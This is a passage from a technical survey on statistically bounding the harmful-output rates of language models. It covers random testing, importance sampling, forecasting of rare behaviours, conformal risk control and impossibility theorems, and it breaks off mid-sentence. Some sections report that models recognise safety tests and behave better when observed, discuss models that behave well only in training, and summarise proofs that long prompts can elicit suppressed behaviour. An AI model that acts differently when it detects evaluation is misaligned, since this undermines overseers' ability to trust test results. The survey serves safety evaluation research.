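The normal curve lets RoMA estimate failure rates too low to appear in the sample, but these estimates depend heavily on the curve's tail. If the threshold is six standard deviations above the average score, a normal curve gives a failure rate of one in a billion. A Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom and the same spread has a similar shape near the middle, but gives a rate of about 27 in a million. A normality test on a few hundred samples would often fail to tell the two apart.

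Levy and Perl report that the assumption often fails for text, because with random typing errors the scores often failed the normality test even after the transformation. RoMA's estimates were still close to the true values in two cases that researchers could check exhaustively (94.44% against 94.61%, and 93.94% against 93.84%). An error of 0.17 percentage points is small for a failure rate of 5%, but it is more than a million times larger than a target failure rate of one in a billion.

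If the normality test fails, they suggest choosing a different range of input variations, such as replacing words with similar ones instead of adding typing errors. That may make the calculation valid, but the certificate would no longer cover typing errors, which users often make.

Their main example is a car's emergency braking system, with aviation's limit of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour. It contains no measurements. They point out that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to work out the required sample size in advance. For a margin of $t$, it is

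$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

With $t = 10^{-9}$ and 99% confidence, this comes to about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images. At a million images a second, the test would take more than 70,000 years. Testing one random change to each image and counting failures would take 4.6 billion tests without a failure to establish the same limit, and it wouldn't assume a bell curve. Both figures are for a failure rate per image, which someone would still have to convert into a rate per hour.

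gRoMA's average also includes only inputs that the classifier labels correctly before any change, so a regulator would have to add the ordinary error rate. Hoeffding's margin accounts for the choice of inputs but not for errors in RoMA's estimate for each one. For failure rates that are common enough to observe, simple counting is the safer choice. RoMA is attractive mainly for rarer failures, and there the unproven shape of the curve does most of the work.

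### Dependent tests and repeated attempts

A Clopper-Pearson bound assumes independent tests. Suppose the phone company writes 300 requests and uses ten paraphrases of each, for 3,000 tests in all. If the chatbot treats all ten paraphrases alike, the company effectively has only 300 tests, and the bound if none fail is 1% instead of 0.1%. A safe approach is to count each group of paraphrases as one test that fails if any of the ten fails.

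Repeating a round of testing until the system passes also invalidates the bound. A system with a failure rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If a developer makes ineffective fixes and runs 3,000 new tests after each one, the chance that at least one of ten rounds has no failures is about 40%. A developer who plans for ten rounds can divide the allowed 5% chance of error among them, using 99.5% confidence for each. Each round then needs about 5,300 tests without a failure to support a bound of 0.1%.

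Reusing the same prompts is worse, because the developer may have fixed the system only for those prompts. Using the same tests to choose a filter's threshold and then to certify the filter causes a similar problem, which calibration methods are designed to handle.

Testers can also mislead themselves by using the results so far to decide when to stop. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* plots the Clopper-Pearson interval for one prompt as samples accumulate, and the interval jumps whenever a harmful response appears. Someone who stops when the bound looks good is more likely to stop just before a jump. To avoid this, testers can fix the number of tests in advance or use a method that remains valid when they check the results repeatedly.

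### Attackers and models that recognise tests

Bounds from random testing don't cover attackers, because attackers choose their prompts. If 0.1% of the prompts in the tester's distribution always produce a harmful answer, someone who samples prompts from it at random will need about 1,000 attempts on average to find one, and can then reuse and share it. Wang and colleagues' adaptive conversations react to refusals in one way, but the bounds hold only for an attacker who follows that program. RoMA excludes deliberate attacks.

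The model can behave differently in testing than in use. If it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 of 3,000 clean tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use, so the bound rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it recognises every test, a clean run provides no such evidence. The calculation resembles the correction for a judge that misses failures, but the share of recognised tests is much harder to measure.

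Since 2025, developers and outside testers have repeatedly reported that advanced models recognise some safety tests. The models' written reasoning sometimes includes remarks that a scenario looks artificial or is probably a test. In some experiments, models behaved worse after researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, which suggests that recognition had contributed to their earlier good behaviour. The effect varies between models and tests, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

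More realistic tests should reduce the problem. The phone company could replay real customer messages, with personal details removed, and connect the chatbot to a convincing copy of its refund program. But ordinary messages include few serious attempts at fraud, so even a large sample would provide little evidence about how the chatbot handles fraudsters.

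## Estimates of failures too rare to observe

If a model passes a million tests without a failure, the rule of three still leaves room for up to 3,000 harmful replies a day in a service that answers a billion daily messages. No developer can practically test a model as often as its users will run it, so researchers try to estimate the rates of failures that seldom or never appear in tests.

### Rare prompts and rare responses

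Suppose the phone company's chatbot reveals another customer's address in one conversation in a million. One customer in a million may use a wording that always triggers the leak, or every conversation may have a one-in-a-million chance of it, whatever the customer types. In the first case, anyone who discovers the wording can repeat the leak at will, but the company can block that wording. In the second, the company has no particular wording to block, and a tester who tries each prompt once will almost certainly miss the leak.

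Most safety tests search for dangerous prompts and take only one or a few responses to each. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this misses. They asked five open-weight models 313 harmful questions without jailbreaks. They first used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 responses to each question at temperature 1. A judge model scored the responses.

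| Model | Questions answered harmfully, greedy decoding | Questions answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With one greedy response per question, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe, and both look much safer than they do after 10,000 samples.

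The judge's false alarms may inflate the right-hand column, because they add up over 10,000 samples, as they do over erase-and-check's many filter runs. But they are unlikely to explain the whole result for Llama-3.1-8B. The same judge flagged only 17.9% of questions for Olmo-3-7B, so it would have to wrongly flag Llama's replies far more often than Olmo's.

### Importance sampling

Plain sampling is impractical for very rare responses. To measure a rate of one in a billion with a standard error of 10% of that rate, a tester would need about 100 billion responses. Importance sampling needs far fewer because the tester draws responses from a different model, the proposal model, which fails much more often, and then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models.

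Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the real model gives response $y$, and $q(y)$ the probability that the proposal model does. Let $h(y)$ be 1 if the judge labels $y$ harmful and 0 if not. Then

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) = \sum_y p(y)\,h(y) = \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,h(y) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

where the $N$ responses $y_i$ come from the proposal model. The ratio $p/q$ is the weight of a response. A tester who has both models can calculate it by multiplying token probabilities.

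For example, suppose the phone company's chatbot has only two possible insults, A and B, and the tester has a ruder version of the chatbot:

| Reply | Real chatbot | Ruder version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult A | 0.00001 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Insult B | 0.00009 | 0.60 | 0.00015 |
| Anything polite | 0.9999 | 0.30 | Not counted |

In 100 replies, the ruder version typically produces A 10 times and B 60 times. The estimate is $(10 \times 0.0001 + 60 \times 0.00015)/100 = 0.0001$, which is the real chatbot's true rate. A hundred replies from the real chatbot would have only a 1% chance of containing any insult.

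A poor proposal model can give a badly wrong estimate without any sign of trouble. Suppose the ruder version produces A half the time but B only once in 10,000 replies. A's weight is now 0.00002, and B's is 0.9. About 99% of the time, a sample of 100 contains no B, and the estimate is about 0.00001, ten times too low. In the remaining 1% or so, a single B raises the estimate to about 0.009, 90 times too high. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a tester who repeats the experiment five times will probably get five similar answers, all far too low.

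Angell and colleagues used less safe versions of the five models as proposals. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from plain sampling, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate of around one in 10,000. The comparison left out questions for which 10,000 plain samples had produced no harmful response, so it doesn't show how well the method works on the rarest failures.

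Estimates that take less compute made it practical to study small changes of wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 questions. They found that rewording could change the chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the chance for another. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised Qwen2.5-7B's estimated rate of harmful responses from 0.02% to 45%.

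To check estimates of much rarer events, researchers need events whose true rates they can find another way. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, mostly used the appearance of one chosen token in a short text. Researchers can calculate its rate accurately from the model's token probabilities, even if the token never appears. For GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, their method needed over 800 times less computation than plain sampling for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. This comparison includes the computation used to train the proposal model. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were typically within a factor of 15 of the true rate.

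The method saved much less computation on more complicated events. When three chosen tokens had to appear in any order, it used at best 11 times less computation than plain sampling, and for the more common combinations it used more. A real failure, such as an agent deleting a database, can happen in far more ways, and nobody has a reference rate to check the estimate against.

Another approach starts with one response and repeatedly rewrites its ending, favouring changes that bring it closer to the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to estimate how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their own events, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

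### Low-probability estimation

The Alignment Research Center has studied rare prompts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem of low-probability estimation. Given a model $M$, a precisely specified distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts and a yes-or-no property $C$ of the output, the task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[\,C(M(x)) = 1\,]$$

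when this probability is too small to measure by random sampling.

One motivation for these estimates is that a model might behave well only when it detects signs that it is in training. A tester could define a distribution of prompts broad enough to give every prompt the model might receive in use some small probability. If the estimated chance of a catastrophic action on this distribution were above zero, the model would be dangerous on some prompt, even if nobody knew which. The definition of a catastrophic action would have to be strict enough that no harmless model could meet it by accident.

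Wu and Hilton's experiments were far simpler, using transformers with one, two and four layers and prompts made of independently chosen random tokens. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as its first choice for the next token. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts to find the true rates, chose tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

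Importance sampling here means drawing prompts from a distribution that favours the chosen token. It works only if the search finds prompts that produce the token. Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding any such prompts. Their best version records the model's internal activity just before it outputs a token, and splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across prompts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 records give about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would lead to the chosen token. This assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

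Importance sampling and extrapolation were both more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because importance sampling relies on a search for failures, which can be impossible. They give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code that looks random. Finding an input with a particular hash is computationally infeasible, but the probability that a random input has that hash is easy to estimate at about one in $2^{256}$. A developer could also train a model to reduce the estimated probability of a failure. With importance sampling, this amounts to training on the failures the search has found, but extrapolation might also reduce failures that no search can find.

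### Scoring an estimate

The choice of the best method depends on how one scores errors. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $\hat p$, Wu and Hilton use the penalty

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returns when its search fails. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not have in practice.

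Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also developed a method that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. For example, nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, together have a one-in-a-billion chance. On Wu and Hilton's test problems, the penalty setting changed how this method ranked against the older extrapolation method. With roughly equal penalties, the new method did better on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate.

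The reference values are also uncertain. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a standard error of about 48%.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer may also want to know how dangerous the worst of users' future prompts will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a method from Anthropic for forecasting this from a small test. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled response shows the unwanted behaviour. Two prompts that have produced only refusals may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion. The difference helps to show how quickly the risk grows as users send more prompts.

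The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the largest of a great number of independent values approximately follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel family, for the score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, where $p$ is now the elicitation probability. The score rises whenever $p$ rises. If $\psi$ follows a Gumbel distribution with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$, the chance that a prompt scores above $\psi$ is

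$$1 - \exp\!\left(-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}$$

for large $\psi$, because $1 - e^{-\varepsilon} \approx \varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Setting the right-hand side equal to $1/n$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\psi_n = \mu + \beta \ln n$$

The top scores should therefore lie on a straight line when plotted against $\ln n$. This also holds if only the tail of the scores behaves like a Gumbel distribution. The developer fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to the number of prompts expected in use.

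Converting the scores back to probabilities gives $-\ln p_n = e^{-\mu} n^{-\beta}$, so every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent of $p_n$ by the same factor. Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has gone from $-6$ to $-4$, a factor of two-thirds. The forecast is then that one prompt in 10,000 has a probability of at least $10^{-2.67}$, or about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has at least $10^{-1.78}$, or about 1.7%.

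Jones and colleagues tested this on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that takes only one run of the model. This measure ignores every other way of giving the same information.

Using 900 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 gave an estimate within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

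Across all sizes, 34% of the forecasts were too low. An unbiased method would produce forecasts that are too low about half the time, so this one tends to be cautious. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the scores of all test prompts instead of fitting a line to the ten highest scores, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

A smaller test used full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. In 75% of the cases where no test prompt had an elicitation probability above 50% but a later prompt did, the forecast had predicted that one would.

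A service can also be risky without any especially bad prompt. If $n$ prompts have elicitation probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and each gets one response, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 probability of producing a failure, the probability of at least one failure is about 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined probability, by drawing the largest individual probabilities from the extended line.

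None of the forecasts extended more than three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would take six. They also assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution and that attackers don't adapt. Even without attackers, the line can miss a separate group of dangerous prompts. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 is in a language that the safety training didn't cover, and the model answers all of those harmfully. A test of 900 prompts has about a 98% chance of containing none of them, in which case the ten highest scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

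Importance sampling could improve the forecasts by estimating the probability that a prompt elicits any harmful response, rather than one fixed sentence. Angell and colleagues tried a related forecast on their 7,725 reworded questions. They used a random 30% to predict how likely the rest were to include a question above a given level of risk, and their predictions were accurate. This was an easy test, because the random split put rewordings of the same question in both groups.

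### From estimates to bounds

None of these methods gives an upper limit on harm that a developer could put in a certificate. Importance sampling can miss harmful responses that the proposal model rarely produces. Yang and colleagues monitor how much the weights vary, but note that the "observed weights cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". Dorman and colleagues calculate confidence intervals by resampling their own data, so the intervals can't account for a kind of response that is missing from the data. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified bounds.

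Importance sampling can still give a valid lower limit. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality it has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true rate. In the first chatbot example, the estimate of 0.0001 therefore implies, with 95% confidence, that the real chatbot insults at least one customer in 200,000. As with Nazeri and colleagues' tree search, proving that a prompt is dangerous is easier than proving that it is safe.

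An upper limit on the real rate requires a cap on the weights. Suppose someone proved that the ruder chatbot is at least 1,000 times as likely as the real one to produce any given insult. No weight could then exceed 0.001. With 10,000 samples and an estimate of 0.0001, Hoeffding's inequality would put the real rate below 0.000112 at 95% confidence. For a real language model, the proof would have to cover every possible harmful response, including those nobody has thought of.

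The tester can also cap the weights at 2 by drawing half the samples from the real model. But if the proposal model never produces some kind of harm, only the samples from the real model can include it. The upper limit therefore can't fall much below $6/N$ for $N$ samples, and a limit of one in a billion would again take billions of samples.

The rule of three gives a loose upper limit for forecasts. If none of 900 test prompts has an elicitation probability above 50%, there could still be about 300 such prompts among 90,000 from the same distribution. A tighter limit would require proof that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the tested prompts, which the test data can't provide.

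## Error rates controlled with calibration data

Conformal risk control adjusts a system until its error rate meets a target, whereas testing and extrapolation measure how often a finished system fails. The developer scores each output, uses labelled examples to choose a threshold, and withholds every output on the wrong side of it. The method grew out of conformal prediction, a branch of statistics whose guarantees require no assumptions about a model's inner workings.

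### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the phone company's filter gives each chatbot reply a risk score from 0 to 1. The company wants at most 1% of replies to be harmful and still reach a customer. It asks staff to label 999 past replies, of which 40 turn out to be harmful, and counts what would have gone out at several thresholds:

| Withhold replies scoring above | Replies sent | Harmful replies sent | Corrected rate |
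|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 985 | 29 | 3.0% |
| 0.6 | 960 | 17 | 1.8% |
| 0.4 | 900 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 740 | 3 | 0.4% |

The corrected rate is the number of harmful replies plus one, divided by 1,000. The added one counts the next reply as harmful, since its label is still unknown. The company picks 0.4, the loosest of these thresholds that meets the target.

In general, let $L_i(\tau)$ be 1 if reply $i$ is harmful and its score is at most $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ labelled replies and a target $\alpha$, the rule is

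$$\hat\tau = \sup\left\{\tau : \frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \alpha\right\}$$

and the guarantee is $\mathbb{E}[L_{n+1}(\hat\tau)] \le \alpha$ for the next reply.

The guarantee requires the labelled replies and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the $n+1$ replies is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards from a shuffled deck. Replies from before and after a price rise are not exchangeable, because the later ones probably contain more complaints.

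The proof uses a second threshold, which someone could choose if they also knew the next reply's label. It is the loosest threshold at which at most a share $\alpha$ of all $n+1$ replies are harmful and sent. Since the next reply is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, its chance of being harmful and sent under this threshold is at most $\alpha$. The same bound holds for the company's threshold, which is at least as strict because the company assumes the worst about the unknown label, and a stricter threshold never sends more harmful replies.

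The proof holds even if the filter is poor. If the scores were random, the company could still meet its target, but it would have to withhold about three quarters of all replies instead of 10%.

The guarantee also holds only on average. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, the average is taken over both the next reply and the choice of calibration data, so a company with an unlucky sample can stay above 1% for as long as it uses that threshold. To be 95% confident that its own threshold meets the target, the company could let through only four harmful replies in the sample instead of nine, by the binomial calculation used for random tests. Very low targets need very large samples. Even if no harmful reply gets through, the corrected rate is $1/(n+1)$, so a target of one in a million requires 999,999 labelled replies.

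### From false claims to harmful actions

An early use of calibration data with chatbots was to remove false statements from their answers. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) had GPT-4 split its answers into separate claims and score each one. The scoring method that worked best was to generate five more answers to the same question and count how many contained the claim. The method then drops every claim scoring below a threshold and merges the rest into a shorter answer.

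To calibrate, the method finds the lowest threshold for each labelled question at which every remaining claim is true. With 49 questions and a target of 80%, it uses the 40th lowest of these thresholds. A new question is equally likely to take any of the 50 places in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of needing a threshold no higher than the one used.

The researchers labelled 50 answers by hand for each of three datasets. For short biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from under a third to about 80%, and the answers kept around half their claims. An answer about the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, kept his newspaper and his books but lost his date of birth and three supposed award nominations. When they repeatedly split the 50 answers into halves for calibration and testing, the share of correct answers had a standard deviation of about nine percentage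 points.

An empty answer counts as correct, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that answers are useful. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) object that filtering can leave gaps in an answer, especially in mathematics, where later steps depend on earlier ones. They instead calibrate the sampling so that the system either draws whole answers that score well or abstains. They report more useful answers for the same guarantee.

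The same calculation works for safety if "harmful" replaces "false". *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that sends an answer, withholds it or passes it on for further handling. The gate needs labels only during calibration. *CORA* (2026) applies the rule to agents that operate phone apps. Its formula measures the harmful actions carried out as a share of all the actions the agent proposes, including those the safeguard stops. The paper describes a 1% setting as allowing no more than 1% of autonomous actions to be harmful, but if the agent carries out only a tenth of its proposed actions, up to 10% of those carried out could be harmful.

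Some filters answer only yes or no, so they give no score to threshold. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) varies the filter's system prompt instead. It searches for a prompt that lets through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the rate of missed attacks below a target at a stated confidence level.

### C-SafeGen's two certificates

*C-SafeGen* describes a system that checks a response as the model writes it. After each claim, roughly a sentence, a guardrail model estimates how likely the text is to be safe. If the margin in favour of "safe" is too small, the software deletes the claim and the model writes another. If the model gets stuck, the software adds random changes to the model's stored internal state so that it will write something different.

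The first certificate bounds the risk of a system with fixed settings. The developer runs the system on calibration prompts, averages the guardrail's risk scores and adds a margin for chance. The paper calculates this margin with two inequalities and uses whichever gives the smaller bound. For example, an average score of 5% on 500 prompts gives a bound of about 7.5% at 95% confidence. The proof limits only the average risk over prompts, although the theorem's wording suggests a limit on the risk of each response.

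For the second certificate, a developer sets a target and tests each candidate setting to find those that meet it. The developer divides the allowed chance of error among the tests, as they would for repeated rounds of random testing.

The experiments used two sizes of Llama 3.1 and harmful requests with optimised suffixes. *C-SafeGen*'s decoding method had the lowest risk of the six methods compared, and the calculated bounds were close to the measured risks. When the target risk was 10%, every certified setting stayed below 10% on the test prompts. The method took about seven seconds per response, or under five when the software reused earlier computation. Generating ten responses and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds.

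All these risks are the guardrail's own scores. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a reply are harmful, and the guardrail scores a tenth of those as almost certainly safe. If the software retries until a reply passes, about 9% of the final replies are harmful, even though their measured risk is close to zero. Certifying actual safety would also require a bound on the guardrail's error rate among the replies it passes.

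Rewriting claim by claim does not generally produce the same distribution as discarding whole unsafe responses, although the paper states that it does. For example, a model might choose equally often between two harmless openings, one of which leads to a harmful ending 99% of the time, while the other never does. Discarding whole unsafe responses leaves the risky opening in about 1% of the output, but rewriting only the ending leaves it in half. The two certificates don't depend on the distributions being the same, because they use risks measured on the system itself.

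### Chains of models

Many services save money by having a cheap model answer first and sending the question to a larger one if the first model's confidence is low. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, divide the permitted error among the models in such a chain. If a model gives the final answer to 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its error rate is 20%, but it adds 2 percentage points to the error rate of the whole chain. At most one model gives the final answer to each question, so these contributions add up to the chain's total.

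Each model must pass a separate test, in which the whole chain runs on $n$ calibration questions. If the model accepts $m$ of its own wrong answers, $(m+1)/(n+1)$ must not exceed the model's share of the error budget. The chain is deployed only if every model passes.

Sun and colleagues tried this with three open models on general knowledge, school mathematics and everyday reasoning. All three models passed on all three datasets when the total budget was 45%, which is a very weak guarantee. The lowest budgets that passed were 35%, 30% and 40%, respectively. In mathematics, the chain failed at 25% even though the three models' contributions added up to only about 18%, because the last model made one more error than its small share allowed.

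The middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than the certified chain on every dataset. If no model is confident enough, the chain returns its most confident answer anyway, and the guarantee doesn't count that answer as an error even if it is wrong. This happened for only 1% of the mathematics questions and none of the others. In a safety system, a wrong answer returned this way could still harm the person who receives it.

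### The least that any method must withhold

When a model makes too many errors, no choice of threshold can avoid withholding a lot. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) gives the minimum. Let $\mu$ be the model's error rate before filtering, $\alpha$ the permitted error rate among the answers it sends, and $p$ the share it sends. The sent answers contribute at most $\alpha p$ to the total error. The withheld ones contribute at most $1-p$, which happens if all of them are wrong. So

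$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

A 72-billion-parameter model had a 24% error rate when picking out names in news text. To reach a target of 10%, it must withhold at least $0.14/0.90$, or 15.6%, of its answers. If 240 of 1,000 answers are wrong, withholding 156 wrong ones leaves 84 errors among the other 844.

The model can reach this minimum only if the score perfectly separates wrong answers from correct ones. If only half of the withheld answers are wrong, the model has to withhold 35% of its answers. If the score is no better than chance, withholding more answers doesn't lower the error rate among those the model sends.

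Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target error rate, using six open models and targets of up to 20%. Kotte certified 51 combinations with the simplest statistical bound, 72 with a bound that accounts for the variance of the errors, and 80 with a bound based on betting. None of the certified combinations exceeded its target on the main test split.

Most of the failures came from the models' error rates and confidence scores and had little to do with the choice of bound. The models reported average confidence of 74% to 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% when extracting data into a fixed format to 80% on one set of factual questions. To meet a target error rate of 10%, a model that is wrong 80% of the time has to withhold at least 78% of its answers. Several of the scores were also little better than chance at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

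For safety, a high floor isn't necessarily a problem, since a company wants to withhold harmful replies anyway. The drawback is that, with an imperfect score, the company also withholds harmless ones.

### Groups hidden by the average

An overall error rate can be low even when one group of users gets much worse results. Suppose 95% of the phone company's replies are in English and 5% are in Welsh. If 0.5% of the English replies and 10% of the Welsh ones are harmful and sent, the overall rate is 0.975%, which meets the 1% target.

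Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, raise this problem for the filtering of false claims, where reliability can vary by topic. They adapt the calibration so that the guarantee can also hold for chosen topics. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) enforces the guarantee separately for each group. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold and risk budget for each type of field in an agent's tool calls. In a refund, for example, a wrong account number matters more than a wrong word in the note to the customer.

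A separate guarantee for each group needs more data. The company needs at least 99 labelled Welsh replies for a 1% target, so it would have to draw about 2,000 replies at random or look for Welsh ones deliberately. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* pools high-risk types that it can't certify individually. The developer also has to name the groups in advance, and nobody can sample people who use a jailbreak that hasn't been discovered yet. If one message in 1,000 comes from such a person and the attack always works, it adds only 0.1 percentage points to the average error rate.

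### When the data change

A change in the mix of users can break a guarantee even if the chatbot treats each group as before. If the Welsh share rises from 5% to 20%, the phone company's overall rate rises from 0.975% to 2.4%. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) can correct for this if the company knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become, which it is unlikely to know when an attacker chooses the inputs. In this example, it would count each Welsh calibration reply four times as heavily.

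Kotte tested thresholds without a correction by calibrating them on one dataset and applying them to another, such as calibrating on news text and applying the threshold to social media posts. In 14 of 16 transfers, the error rate among the answers sent exceeded the 10% target. Before filtering, error rates on the new data were 40% to 84%, so meeting the target would have required withholding at least a third of the answers at the lowest error rate and at least 82% at the highest.

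Adaptive conformal inference, which moves the threshold after each observed result, also failed on 14 of the 16. This result may not apply to adaptive methods in general, because the update rule in Kotte's paper lowers the threshold after errors, which lets more answers through, when it should raise it. With more gradual changes, the adaptive version exceeded the target in only one of 25 cases, compared with 15 for a fixed threshold.

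Anytime-valid monitoring is a more reliable response. It keeps checking the error rate during use, and its guarantee holds however often someone looks at the results. One such monitor treats each labelled answer as a bet that the error rate is below 10%. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.05 after each correct answer and by 0.55 after each error. If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is $0.9 \times 1.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 1$, so the stake doesn't grow on average. If the rate is always 10% or more, the chance that the stake ever reaches 10 is at most 10%. Without errors, the stake reaches 10 after 48 correct answers, and each error adds about 12 to the number of correct answers needed.

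A monitor of this general type, which withholds answers until it has enough evidence, met the target on all 16 of Kotte's transfers. On easier data, where the target was achievable, it still sent 65% to 97% of the answers.

The monitor needs feedback on the answers it withholds as well as those it sends. Kotte proves that a method with feedback only on the answers it sends can't guarantee the target under arbitrary shifts unless it sends nothing. Once such a method has stopped sending answers, the only way to check whether it is safe to resume is to send some to users, and those answers may be wrong.

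Feedback is easy to get when a program can check the answers, but somebody has to judge whether a reply is harmful. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) reduces this work by labelling a small random sample and using it to bound the recent error rate. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) lists other monitors that use few true labels or a second model that predicts errors. It also warns that if a model keeps adapting while it monitors itself, its scores can become dependent on one another, which breaks exchangeability.

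Labelling fewer replies also delays the alarm. Suppose the phone company reverses the bet, so that errors raise the stake by 45% and correct replies lower it by 5%. If half of all replies suddenly became harmful, the stake would typically reach 10 after about 14 labelled replies. If staff label one reply in 100, the chatbot will have written about 1,400 replies by then, about 700 of them harmful.

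## Proofs that some guarantees are impossible

Kotte's minimum share of withheld answers is a small impossibility result, because no confidence score can go below it. Other researchers have proved broader negative theorems about safety training, filters and tests for hidden flaws. Like certificates, these theorems depend on assumptions. A theorem that covers every model also rules out more than one that only proves a method fails on some model.

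### Training that makes a behaviour rare

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions a long enough prompt can bring out behaviour that safety training has made rare but not impossible. They treat the model as a mixture of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

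Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the ill-behaved component before the model receives a prompt. Every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and the ill-behaved component's average score is at most $\gamma$, a negative number, whatever the prompt. The two components must also stay distinguishable. In text from the ill-behaved component, each further sentence must favour that component by more than $\beta$ on average, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. Then some prompt of

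$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives these lengths in sentences, rounded up:

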